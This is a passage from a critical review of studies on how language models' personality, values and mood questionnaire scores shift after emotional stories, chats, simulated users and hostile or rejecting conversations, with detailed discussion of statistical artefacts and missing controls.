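Ben-Zion and colleagues report an average score of 44.4 after relaxation, but the 25 scores they print average 45.3. By either figure, the exercises removed about three-fifths of the rise. The most effective exercise, which GPT-4 wrote to suit a chatbot, left an average score of 35.6, and the least effective, which described a winter scene, left 54.0. After the military account, no exercise brought the score below 45.

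To test whether text length explained the changes in anxiety scores, the researchers replaced the trauma account with 300 words about two-chamber legislatures, and the relaxation exercise with a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual. The legislature text produced lower anxiety scores than any of the trauma accounts, and the manual lowered the scores less than any of the relaxation exercises. This is good evidence that the content of the texts affected the scores.

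It is unclear whose anxiety GPT-4 was rating. The prompt contained a first-person account, such as one of an attack, followed by statements to rate, such as "I am tense". GPT-4 may have answered as the person in the account. A reader who estimated how that person felt would also give high ratings after an attack and lower ones after a breathing exercise, without becoming anxious. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the ratings and do not claim that GPT-4 has feelings. Even so, users would learn something different from a change in GPT-4's ratings of itself than from a change in its ratings of a narrator.

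The researchers hoped that relaxation text would reduce the biases that Coda-Forno and colleagues had linked to anxious prompts, but they measured only anxiety scores and did not test for bias. The University of Zurich, where several of them work, notes in its announcement that nobody yet knows how the results apply to other models, other languages or longer conversations. The researchers also inserted the exercises as fixed passages, whereas in therapy-style dialogue a model answers questions about itself.

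### Music, chess and jokes before a values questionnaire

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, looked for shifts in answers when the preceding text had no obvious connection to the questionnaire, unlike frightening text before an anxiety scale. They tested a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, mainly on two questionnaires about values. One measures ten personal values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. The other measures six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and indulgence (the free enjoyment of life and fun).

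They varied the prior context in two ways:

- They put the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about a type of music before each item: classical, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.
- They had GPT-3.5 chat with GPT-4, which played a human user, about chess, history, a poem, a grammar correction or a joke. The user sent an opening message, the two models exchanged five more, and the questionnaire item followed as a message from the user.

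A separate test kept the content the same but presented the question as a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code. Every condition was repeated with 50 random orders of the answer options.

The topic of the chat and the format of the question each significantly changed the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs changed nine of the values and four of the dimensions. The researchers lowered the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests (from the usual 0.05 to 0.005 for the personal values). One of the largest differences was in stimulation, the value placed on excitement and novelty, between the jazz and gospel paragraphs. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on indulgence after the chat about a joke than after the one about grammar.

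Some of these results are less surprising than the researchers' term, the "unexpected perspective shift effect", implies, because jokes are related to fun, and gospel music to religion and tradition. Each type of music was represented by a single paragraph, so a difference between jazz and gospel could come from any feature of those two paragraphs. The tests compared the contexts with one another, not with giving the questionnaire with nothing before it, so they show that scores depend on the topic but not how far any topic moves a score from its baseline.

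The cultural questionnaire's scoring also makes small changes in answers look large. Each score combines four answers. The indulgence score is 35 × (q1 − q2) + 40 × (q3 − q4), where q1 to q4 are answers from 1 to 5, so changing one answer by one point moves the score by 35 or 40.

Kovač and colleagues (2023) also compared GPT-3.5's shifts with changes that psychologists have measured in people, using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The largest changes they took from the human studies had a d of 0.53. One was in how much people valued conformity between ages 20 and 28, and the other was in benevolence after people read an article written to increase it. GPT-3.5's largest shift had a d of −5.86, and every change of context they tested moved at least one value by more than 0.53. They conclude that changing the topic affects the model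 more than eight years of early adulthood affects a person.

The effect size d divides a change in score by a standard deviation. In the human studies, the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, but for GPT-3.5 it measures how much one model's score varies when the answer options change order. For example, if a chat changes a value score by 0.3 points on a six-point scale, d is 0.33 when people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, but 6 when the model's 50 runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers call their analogy between people and option orders imperfect but sound. It is sound for showing that the model's shifts are not chance, but it cannot show that they are larger than human changes. Comparing the changes in scale points would show which are larger.

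Of the experiments in this group, these chats come closest to ordinary use, but they are few and short. Grammar correction is the only editing task, and asking a values question in C++ syntax is not a programming task, because the model doesn't write or fix a program. None of these experiments gave a model the questionnaire after it had debugged code for an hour or revised a long document. The results show that a short, everyday exchange could change GPT-3.5's scores, but not how much a working session would.

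### Whether characters keep their order across topics

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač and colleagues studied how the characters a model plays rank on each value, rather than their average scores. They calculated how closely the ranking after a chat on one topic matched the ranking after a chat on another.

The rank correlation can be calculated as 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of characters and d is the number of places a character moves. Suppose a model plays five characters, and their order on benevolence is A, B, C, D, E after a chat about chess and B, A, C, E, D after a chat about a joke. Four characters have each moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the order were reversed, the correlation would be −1.

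When the models played characters, they generally did poorly at keeping the characters' scores in the same order across topics. The Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families did better than the Llama 2 and Phi families. For a designer who wants a brave character and a timid one, a change in order is a more serious fault than a rise in both scores, because after some topics the timid character would seem braver. This test also avoids the problem with Cohen's d, since it compares characters with one another rather than with the noise in a single model's answers.

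### Locations and life events in PTCBENCH

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire, before and after describing a situation to them. The questionnaire scores each trait out of 60. The situations were six locations (a bar, restaurant, campus, home, vehicle and workplace) and six life events (the birth of a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and job loss). The researchers chose them because psychologists had already studied how people's personality scores change in those places or after those events.

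They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two software frameworks for running models as agents, both using GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini has the most usable figures of the models with detailed results. The table gives its standardized changes (the change in each trait score divided by its standard deviation). An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

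| Event | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth of a child | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Divorce | −0.34 | −1.76* | −1.68* | −1.26* | 2.27* |
| New relationship | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Marriage | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Graduation | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Job loss | −0.17 | −1.73* | −1.46* | −0.66 | 1.83* |

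Only divorce and job loss had clear effects. Neuroticism rose the most, conscientiousness and extraversion fell by similar amounts, and openness barely changed. Divorce raised GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism by 11.6 points and lowered its extraversion by 10.3. In the detailed results, the locations had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini. The largest average change was 0.06 points, and the standard errors were about ten times as large.

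Gemini's standardized changes were very large because its repeated answers hardly varied, so each change was divided by a tiny standard deviation. Its extraversion, for example, fell by 18.5 standard deviations after the text about divorce, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 33.4. Kovač and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with Cohen's d, which can make the model with the most consistent answers appear to change the most.

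The remaining results need more caution because the paper's text and tables disagree. Yu and colleagues write that Gemini's openness and extraversion rose in most locations, by up to 10 points. Their table shows both traits falling at all six locations, by no more than 0.17. They also write that divorce lowered Claude's conscientiousness and agreeableness by more than 12 points each and raised its neuroticism by more than 14. In the table, the standardized changes for these three traits are 0.13, 0.01 and −0.10.

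Each of Claude's values equals the human value from earlier psychological studies multiplied by a constant for that trait: 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. The GPT-OSS values are also fixed multiples of the human ones, between 1.5 and 1.9 depending on the trait. The match holds for all 30 combinations of the six events and five traits, apart from rounding. In the table of locations, both models' values are nearly fixed multiples of Gemini's. Separate tests of separate models would not produce such a pattern, so the Claude and GPT-OSS columns should not count as independent measurements unless the researchers can explain it.

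The agent frameworks are also hard to judge. Yu and colleagues report that AutoGen was the least stable system, with conscientiousness falling by nearly 20 points in several locations, while GPT-4o-mini by itself fell by about 2. If that is right, the software around a model can change its scores far more than the situation does. But the abstract of *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, which presents an earlier workshop version of the benchmark called LLMPTBench, lists AutoGen with Gemini as a system with "rigid trait stability". The two findings conflict unless AutoGen's settings changed between the papers.

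Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning in the situations that had changed its trait scores the most. They write that divorce and job loss often went with lower accuracy on analytical tasks, but in their summary of the same experiment they write that stressful situations tended to improve reasoning. Because these statements seem to conflict, they don't support a conclusion about reasoning.

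### Obedience to the prompt

PTCBENCH's design would not show that a situation changes a model's character, even if all its numbers were correct. The prompt for the second test named a place and an event, told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", and said that both might subtly influence its thoughts and reactions. It also gave the model its earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, and asked it to retake the test "under this new situation".

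A model that follows instructions well would change its answers, for example by raising its neuroticism score after divorce because people expect a divorced person to be anxious. Its earlier scores, still in the conversation, would give it a baseline. Psychologists call such hints about the expected result demand characteristics, and try to avoid them by hiding an experiment's purpose from participants. The earlier scores could instead have encouraged the model to stay close to them, so the direction of the error is unclear.

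Yu and colleagues found that instructions could change GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score by almost 32 points. It scored 52.5 when told to play a person with high extraversion and 20.9 when told to play one with low extraversion. The divorce scenario lowered its score by 10.3 points, and an instruction to act as someone in the middle of a divorce could easily account for that.

Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini one of these personas and then a situation. Divorce raised neuroticism by 6.2 points for personas with low neuroticism and lowered it by 2.7 points for personas with high neuroticism. They interpret this as the persona controlling how the model reacts to stress. A simpler explanation is that the low personas started near the bottom of the scale, at an average of 13.5, and the high ones near the top, at 55.1, so any disturbance would push the low scores up and the high ones down.

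The other experiments gave the models less direction. Kovač and colleagues (2023) did not tell GPT-3.5 to consider the music paragraph or the chat, so the shifts they found are unlikely to come from simply following an instruction. GPT-3.5 could still have treated the paragraph as relevant, since users who put text before a question usually want it to affect the answer. Ben-Zion and colleagues told GPT-4 to report its current state. The state scale requires this instruction, but it also directs the model to the account it has just received.

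### Controls that could separate the causes

An emotional text could shift a model's answers by causing something like a mood, which affects answers on many subjects without the text asking for this. The model could also be following an instruction, or responding to words shared by the text and the questionnaire. Shared words are a real possibility in the STICSA experiment, because the scale covers bodily anxiety and several of the anxious texts describe it. One lists a rapid heartbeat, sweaty palms and clamminess, and another describes quick, shallow breathing. A model could rate a statement about its body higher because it had just been given a similar sentence.

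The neutral texts in these experiments control for length and the mere presence of text, but they cannot separate the explanations above, because a paragraph about cookies contains neither an emotional event nor the vocabulary of anxiety. The table lists four controls that could separate them and the result each explanation predicts.

| Control | Mood-like carry-over | Following an instruction | Shared words |
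|---|---|---|---|
| The same story, with no instruction to consider it | Shift remains | Shift disappears | Shift remains |
| The same story, with an instruction to set it aside | Shift mostly remains | Shift disappears | Shift mostly remains |
| A frightening story without any of the scale's vocabulary | Shift remains | Shift remains if the instruction does | Shift disappears |
| A medical leaflet about sweating and heart rate | Little shift | Little shift | Shift appears |

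The first control would be easy to add to PTCBENCH. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's neuroticism score is 28 with no situation and 40 after a job loss with the instruction to immerse itself. The researchers would also test the job loss without the instruction, and the instruction with an uneventful situation, such as a quiet afternoon at home. If those scores were 31 and 28, job loss alone would account for 3 of the 12 points, and the other 9 would appear only when it was combined with the instruction. Yu and colleagues tested only the model with no situation and with both the situation and the instruction.

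Testing items unrelated to the story would also help. If an account of a car crash lowered the model's trait openness or changed how much it valued tradition, words shared by the story and the questionnaire would be unlikely to explain the change.

The most useful control for Ben-Zion's experiment would be to ask GPT-4 the same 20 items twice after each account, once about the narrator and once about the assistant answering. If the two sets of scores were about the same, GPT-4 was probably rating the narrator in the original experiment. If the assistant's scores rose by only a few points while the narrator's rose by 37, the effect on the assistant would be much smaller than the published figures suggest.

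## Friendly, cynical and hostile users

In the experiments with stories and situations, researchers fixed the text in advance. Real users react to each reply, and their manner may be cheerful, sour or anxious. To test whether a chatbot's trait scores change with the user's manner, Xing and colleagues ran 1,000 of their simulated conversations with each of seven chatbots.

### Seven chatbots and a hundred characters

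GPT-4o mini played the user in every conversation, and the chatbot was one of seven models from 2024 or early 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3, Phi 4, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 2 2B). For each conversation, the researchers randomly drew one of 100 characters for the user and one of 50 scenarios. Each character was described in a single line, such as "Chronically Cynical: distrusts all motives, sees the worst in every situation". The scenario gave each side a role, such as doctor and patient, but the chatbot had no instructions about its personality. Both models took the questionnaire before and after their twenty turns, the second time with the whole dialogue in the input.

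In one conversation, Phi 4 played a doctor and the user was a compulsive gossip waiting for test results. The doctor's first reply calmly gave a normal result, but its last was excited about the patient's plans to spread the news and ended in emojis. Several replies told the patient to enjoy being the centre of attention, and one extraversion item is "Don't mind being the center of attention". So the shared-words problem from the anxiety experiments can also arise in ordinary conversation.

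Nearly all of the 100 simulated users were extreme characters, each defined by a fault or by a virtue carried to excess, such as "Pathologically Generous". Fewer than 100 were distinct, since six names appear twice and three characters are obsessed with saving money. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are unlikely to resemble the simulated ones, and expect the same patterns in real use to a lesser extent.

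Including extreme users also raises the correlation between the user's score and the chatbot's shift, because the wider range of user scores makes the effect larger relative to the noise. Suppose the correlation is 0.38 with simulated users, and real users differ from one another half as much. If each point of user agreeableness still moved the chatbot by the same amount, and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.20.

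The characters were at least recognisable in the dialogue. When the researchers showed GPT-4o mini 500 of the conversations and asked which of four characters the user was playing, it chose correctly 90.6% of the time, and 77.6% when the wrong options were similar to the right one. But GPT-4o mini had also written the user's messages, so it may have recognised the characters more easily than a human reader would.

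### How closely the scores followed the user

A positive correlation between the user's score on a trait and the chatbot's shift on the same trait means that the chatbot mirrored the user. For example, the warmer the user was, the more the chatbot's agreeableness score rose. The table gives the average correlation across the seven chatbots. The last column combines it with the standard deviation of the shifts to estimate how much further the chatbot's score moved when the user's score was one standard deviation higher.

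| Trait | Average correlation | 95% interval | Variance explained | Extra shift on the 10–50 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.33 to 0.43 | 14% | 2.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.41 | 12% | 1.7 |
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.34 | 9% | 1.4 |
| Imagination | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 7% | 1.2 |

The chatbot mirrored users' emotional stability least. The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the user's agreeableness accounts for about 14% of the variation in the chatbot's agreeableness shift. The rest comes from other sources, including the scenario, the user's other traits and retest noise. If both quantities are normally distributed, the shift is larger than average for about 62% of users who are more agreeable than average, compared with 50% by chance. An extra shift of 2.1 points is about a fifth of a point per item.

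The effect is modest but almost certainly real. With 1,000 conversations, any correlation above about 0.06 is statistically significant, and the researchers assigned the characters at random. When they repeated the experiment with the answer options in reverse order, the raw scores changed slightly, but the pattern of correlations stayed the same.

The less emotionally stable the user, the more the chatbot's agreeableness rose. This correlation was strong, averaging −0.30 between the user's emotional stability and the chatbot's shift in agreeableness, but it was not mirroring. It may be because most of the scenarios cast the chatbot as a helper, such as a therapist, teacher or customer service representative, and a frightened or volatile user needs more soothing. After ten comforting replies, the chatbot rates statements such as "Make people feel at ease" with those replies in its input.

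The user's traits may also be correlated. The character "Overly Dependent", for example, probably scores low on emotional stability and high on agreeableness, so a correlation with one trait could partly reflect the other. Regressing the chatbot's score on all five user traits would separate their effects. Xing and colleagues included all five in their regressions but reported only which features mattered most.

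The researchers describe the relationship as asymmetric because the chatbot's starting scores did not predict any change in the user's. The design makes that result likely, since they gave the user a character to keep and the chatbot none. A real person without such instructions might well be influenced by the chatbot.

### What the starting score predicts

Xing and colleagues also tried to predict each shift from features such as the user's scores, the chatbot's starting scores, the length of the replies and the formality of the scenario. They fitted one linear regression per trait to 80% of the 7,000 conversations and tested them on the rest. The regressions explained 25% of the variance for extraversion, 42% for conscientiousness, 46% for imagination, 60% for agreeableness and 64% for emotional stability.

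These percentages look like evidence that personality shifts are predictable. But the most influential features were the chatbot's starting scores, which noise alone would link to the shift. To see how strong that link can be, call the first score X, the second Y and the shift D = Y − X. Suppose the two scores are completely unrelated and have the same variance σ². Then:

- the variance of the shift is σ² + σ² = 2σ²
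- the covariance of X and D is Cov(X, Y) − Var(X) = 0 − σ² = −σ²
- the correlation of X and D is −σ² / (σ × σ√2) = −1/√2, or about −0.71

The square of −0.71 is 0.5, so the starting score alone would explain half the variance of the shift, even though it is unrelated to the second score. For example, if a chatbot averages 40 and happens to score 46 the first time, its second score will still average 40, so its expected shift is −6. If it first scores 34, the expected shift is +6.

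The two scores are probably positively correlated, which makes the artefact smaller. If their correlation is ρ and their variances are equal, the starting score explains (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance of the shift, or 25% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 0.8. Xing and colleagues do not report ρ, so the size of the artefact in their data is unknown. Three of their five percentages are below the 50% expected if the scores were uncorrelated.

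Emotional stability had the weakest mirroring but the most predictable shifts, while extraversion had the third-strongest mirroring but the least predictable shifts. The shifts were therefore predictable mostly for reasons other than the user's character. The limits of the scale may be one reason, since a chatbot that starts at 48 out of 50 can rise by only two points.

The artefact does not invalidate the whole regression. Because the starting score is among the predictors, a regression predicting the second score would give the same errors and the same coefficient for every other feature. Those errors are typically 3.3 to 3.9 points on the 10–50 scale, and they are the fairer summary of how well anyone could predict a chatbot's score after a conversation.

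Subtracting the first score from the second can also understate the user's influence, because noise in the first score weakens the correlation between the shift and the user's character. If the two scores had equal variance and were unrelated, a correlation of 0.38 with the shift would mean a correlation of 0.38 × √2 ≈ 0.54 with the second score. If ρ, the correlation between the two scores, were above 0.5, the subtraction would remove more noise than it added. This criticism therefore doesn't overturn the mirroring result, and 0.38 may be too low for some chatbots.

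### Length, size and an instruction to resist

To see when the shifts happen, Xing and colleagues ran 100 longer conversations with Mistral Small 3, with 30 messages from each side, and gave the chatbot the questionnaire after each of its replies. Most of the change came in the first few exchanges. Extraversion and emotional stability stopped changing within five turns, while conscientiousness kept changing for up to ten. The chatbot had no assigned persona, so these runs do not show whether models drop a character over a long conversation.

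The researchers plotted the average change in the chatbot's scores from one turn to the next. The opposite effects of friendly and cynical users would cancel in that average, as they would in the mean shift, so the curve could be flat while individual scores kept moving. Calculating the correlation between the user's score and the chatbot's after each turn would show whether mirroring levels off as well. The average changes were mostly positive, so the chatbot's scores rose overall. The users were as often unpleasant as pleasant, so the rise probably came from something that all the conversations shared, such as the chatbot's helpful role.

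Xing and colleagues conclude from the seven chatbots that larger models adapt more, but their comparisons within model families are mixed. Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights mirrored the user more strongly than the 2-billion version. In Llama 3.1, the smaller version mirrored the user more. Of the 25 pairs of a user trait and a chatbot trait, 13 were significantly correlated in the 8-billion version and only seven in the 70-billion version. The two sizes of Qwen 2.5 hardly differed. The seven chatbots differ in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain the general trend.

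The researchers also tested whether an instruction could stop GPT-4o mini from adapting to the user. They ran 500 conversations with a prompt that included an instruction beginning "DO NOT change your personality from your default state" and forbidding the model to imitate the user. This did not significantly reduce the effect. Telling the model to mirror the user strengthened it, with 21 of the 25 correlations significant and nine above 0.3 in absolute value.

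Xing and colleagues take the failure to resist as a sign that adaptation is deeply embedded in the models, but their test is too weak to show that. With 1,000 ordinary conversations and 500 with the instruction, a correlation of 0.38 would have to fall to about 0.28 for the difference to be significant, so the instruction could have removed a quarter of the effect without being detected. They also tried only one wording on one small model. The instruction concerned the chatbot's replies, and GPT-4o mini could have obeyed it and still produced a transcript that raised its agreeableness score, just as a doctor can reassure an anxious patient without imitating them.

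### Real conversations from WildChat

Xing and colleagues then looked for the same effect in conversations with real people. They took 600 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and cut long ones to 20 turns. They gave GPT-4o mini each conversation as if it had written ChatGPT's replies, and then gave it the questionnaire. The table compares the standard deviation of the shifts with the one from the simulated conversations. The last column divides the WildChat figure by ten, the number of items per trait.

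| Trait | Simulated users | WildChat users | WildChat, per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.43 | 2.34 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 5.64 | 3.91 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.03 | 3.51 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 5.47 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| Imagination | 4.52 | 2.94 | 0.29 |

The agreeableness figure of 3.91 is 0.39 points per item on the 1–5 scale. After a typical conversation, the score was about four points from the average, equivalent to moving four of the ten answers by one step.

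The researchers call these shifts substantial and attribute the smaller spread to real users being less extreme. Neither interpretation is secure, because they did not measure a starting score for each conversation. Instead, they subtracted GPT-4o mini's average score in the simulated experiments from every WildChat score. Subtracting a constant leaves the spread unchanged, so the WildChat figures are the spread of the scores after the conversations, including retest noise. They would be the same whether the conversations had all left the average unchanged or all moved it by ten points.

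The table cannot show whether real users change a chatbot's scores less than simulated users do. The simulated figures include noise from two questionnaires, while the WildChat figures include noise from only one. If a chatbot's two scores were unrelated and had equal variance, the second score alone would have a spread of 5.64/√2 ≈ 4.0 for agreeableness, almost the same as the 3.91 from WildChat. The simulated figures also seem to pool all seven chatbots, because they match the spread implied by the errors of the pooled regressions, whereas the WildChat figures come from GPT-4o mini alone.

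WildChat users never took a personality test, so GPT-4o mini estimated their traits from the transcripts. Its estimates correlated positively with its own scores on the same traits, most strongly for extraversion (0.38). But GPT-4o mini produced both sets of scores from the same text, which includes the chatbot's replies. An exchange full of exclamation marks could lead it to rate both the user and itself as outgoing, whoever had set the tone. The link between unstable users and agreeable chatbots was absent, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the removal of toxic conversations from the dataset. Real users may also rarely bring ChatGPT the kind of problems raised in simulated therapy.

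*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses questionnaire answers from models without a user, from chat interfaces that particular people have been using, and from those people themselves. The questionnaires include a Big Five inventory and scales for anxiety, depression and narcissism. Because users answer for themselves, their scores don't depend on the model. However, people also choose how they use a chatbot, so a match between a user's scores and the chatbot's could arise without the user's character having caused it.

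### How often users mistreat a model

Some of Xing and colleagues' hundred characters are unpleasant, but these are mostly difficult customers, and the researchers do not report results for individual characters. Abuse of the chatbot itself seems to be fairly rare. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 777,453 English conversations, containing about 1.5 million user messages, from the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of the dataset's conversations took place between April and August 2023 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

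Zeng and colleagues looked for hostile messages using the harassment and hate labels that came with the dataset and a list of phrases in eight categories, such as insults, threats and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Both methods also flag many messages that don't attack the chatbot, such as a request for a racist joke or an angry email the user has pasted in. They therefore had a model judge samples of the flagged messages and reduced the counts to correct for these false alarms.

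| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Harassment labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The total is 0.90% of user messages, with a 95% interval from 0.82% to 0.99%. Jailbreaks make up about 0.35% of messages and pressure for sexual content 0.32%, so insults and threats are probably a minority of the total. Many of the jailbreaks are copies of the same few templates.

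Zeng and colleagues warn that people come to the arena to probe models, so the 0.90% rate may not hold for ordinary assistants. They also checked 29 messages neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. The rate therefore leaves out some mistreatment, but the sample is too small to correct it.

Among the first twelve user messages of a conversation, both detectors flagged the first most often (2.43% for the phrase list and 1.44% for the harassment labels). Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were also most common in the first message, at 1.14%, and about half as common in the second. By contrast, in conversations with at least twelve user messages, the share flagged for insults, threats and profanity rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, before any correction for false alarms. The phrase list was also more likely to flag a message when the model had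 just apologised (3.16% against 1.66%), perhaps because apologies and anger both follow from a task that is going badly. If so, some hostile messages arrive when the model's input already contains a history of failure, a situation that several experiments from 2026 recreate.

### Repeated rejection and insults

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks and rejected their answers, whatever they were. The tasks included number puzzles with no solution and questions from real users. In most conditions the rejections were neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), and in one they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10, so the scores are not self-reports.

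Google's Gemma and Gemini models expressed far more distress than the others. In conversations with seven neutral rejections and no insults, over 70% of the runs with Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher for distress, and the model's average score rose from 1.5 on the first reply to 5.5 on the eighth. Some replies broke down into capital letters and pleas to give up. Fewer than 1% of replies from models outside these two families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored 5 or higher.

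Soligo and colleagues traced the difference to post-training by having six models continue the same half-finished replies. Without post-training, the three model families expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. As in the simulated conversations, prompting had limited effect. Adding reassuring messages lowered Gemma's average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or higher. Training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

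None of this involved a questionnaire, but Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) did use one in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, though only on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model the negative half of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a mood questionnaire with scores from 10 to 50, in a separate copy of each conversation so that the answers could not influence what followed. A judge model also rated the frustration in the replies from 0 to 10.

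Each of their four settings had twelve scenarios, and each scenario had a matched control with the same task and number of turns but nothing to cause frustration. The table gives the judge's average ratings.

| Setting | Rejections | Rating | Rating in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | 4.25 |
| Dismissive user who keeps changing the goal | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
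| User in distress | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The matched controls make this stronger evidence than a comparison between the rejected puzzles and a new session. Impossible puzzles produced a rating of 3.08 even without any rejection, so a researcher who made that comparison would have attributed the whole effect to the user when more than half of it came from the task.

Negative mood scores also rose, but they did not rise in step with the judge's frustration ratings. Of the three rejection settings, the one with the dismissive user raised mood scores the most and judged frustration the least. After a final neutral message, mood scores stayed high, while judged frustration fell to almost nothing. One explanation is that a mood rating depends on the whole transcript, including the rejections, while the tone of a reply depends mainly on the latest message.

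Models with different training can reply differently to the same hostile conversation. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma in five ways, some of them meant to make it calmer, and gave every version the same histories, each with seven rejections that the original had received. The replies of all five were judged less frustrated than the original's, by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

PANAS measures temporary states, so a rise after rejection is roughly what we would expect. No experiment described here gave a model a Big Five inventory after a user insulted it and compared the scores with those from a matched conversation without insults. It remains unclear whether abuse changes trait scores, and how any change would compare with the effect of an ordinary cynical customer.

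Other measures fall after hostile conversations, but also after some that aren't hostile. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* collected preference reports from 56 models after different kinds of conversation and converted them into scores, with zero separating good experiences from bad ones. Violent threats scored −1.33 and jailbreak attempts −1.63, but conversations with a non-hostile user in crisis scored −1.34. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30. A low score may therefore reflect a distressing subject as much as hostility.

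*The Pain Axis* (2026) separated these two possibilities by taking 60 scenarios in which a user insults or dismisses the model and rewriting them, with as few changes as possible, so that users aimed the same words at themselves. It then compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, on the two versions. Across 25 models, the internal pattern that the paper associates with pain responded more strongly to insults aimed at the model. These paired scenarios would suit a questionnaire experiment well, because the vocabulary is nearly identical and only the target changes.

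However, a model's questionnaire answers may be weak evidence of such internal patterns. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added patterns for pain, sadness and fear to models' activations, asked the models what had happened to them, and compared these reports with those the same models gave from the text alone. Adding the pattern made little difference. In one test, a Llama model chose "a non-emotional push" in 15 of 120 trials with the fear pattern and in 20 of 120 without it. The largest advantage from adding a pattern was 8 trials out of 120, in detecting that something had changed. If other models behave the same way, a higher mood score after an hour of insults mostly reflects what the model read in the transcript, and a model that had only been shown someone else's transcript might give the same answers.

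## Conversations in which the model talks about itself

If a model's questionnaire answers mostly reflect the transcript, text about the model itself should matter more than text about anyone else. Respondents rate how accurately an item such as "Worry about things" describes them. A story about a car crash bears on that rating only indirectly, because its narrator may not speak for the model. But if the model wrote ten messages earlier that it constantly fears letting people down, the transcript already contains an answer, and "very inaccurate" would contradict it.

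A model's description of itself can affect its later answers even if it is false. For example, a chatbot asked about its childhood may write that it grew up in a small town, and that sentence stays in the input for every later question. The invented background can guide answers to items in any format, whereas copying an earlier answer letter only helps when the next item has the same format.

Chance statements a model makes about itself can also shift its scores. Suppose a model scores 3.4 on extraversion with no prior conversation. In one conversation it happens to write that it sings karaoke every Friday, and it then scores 4.0. In another it writes that it prefers to read alone, and it scores 2.8. The average is still 3.4, but the model shows a different personality in each conversation, and will probably keep it until that conversation ends.

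Ben-Zion and colleagues wrote the trauma accounts for their experiment. In two other studies, the researchers only asked questions, and the models wrote their own stories.

### Thirty-six personal questions

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had two copies of the same model answer 36 questions from a 1997 psychology experiment on creating closeness between people. The questions cover such topics as whom you would invite to dinner, how you feel about your mother, and when you last cried in front of someone. The copies answered each question one after the other, with the whole conversation so far in the input. The researchers ran 20 conversations with each of nine models, at a temperature of 0.7.

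The models answered questionnaires after questions 12, 24 and 36. There are fourteen questionnaires in the paper's main text and results, with 40 subscales in total, although the appendix gives the number of questionnaires as fifteen. Twelve of the subscales measure personality, including the Big Five, and six measure how the model rates its conversation partner as a friend. The models answered each questionnaire ten times at temperature 0.

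For each subscale, the researchers tested whether the three measurements differed overall and then which pairs differed. They describe a subscale as unchanged if neither test was significant. However, their counts of unchanged subscales also include those where the overall test was significant but no pair differed significantly. The table gives their counts next to a stricter count, taken from their detailed results, of only the subscales where the overall test was not significant.

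| Model | Personality, published (of 12) | Personality, strict | All subscales, published (of 40) | All subscales, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
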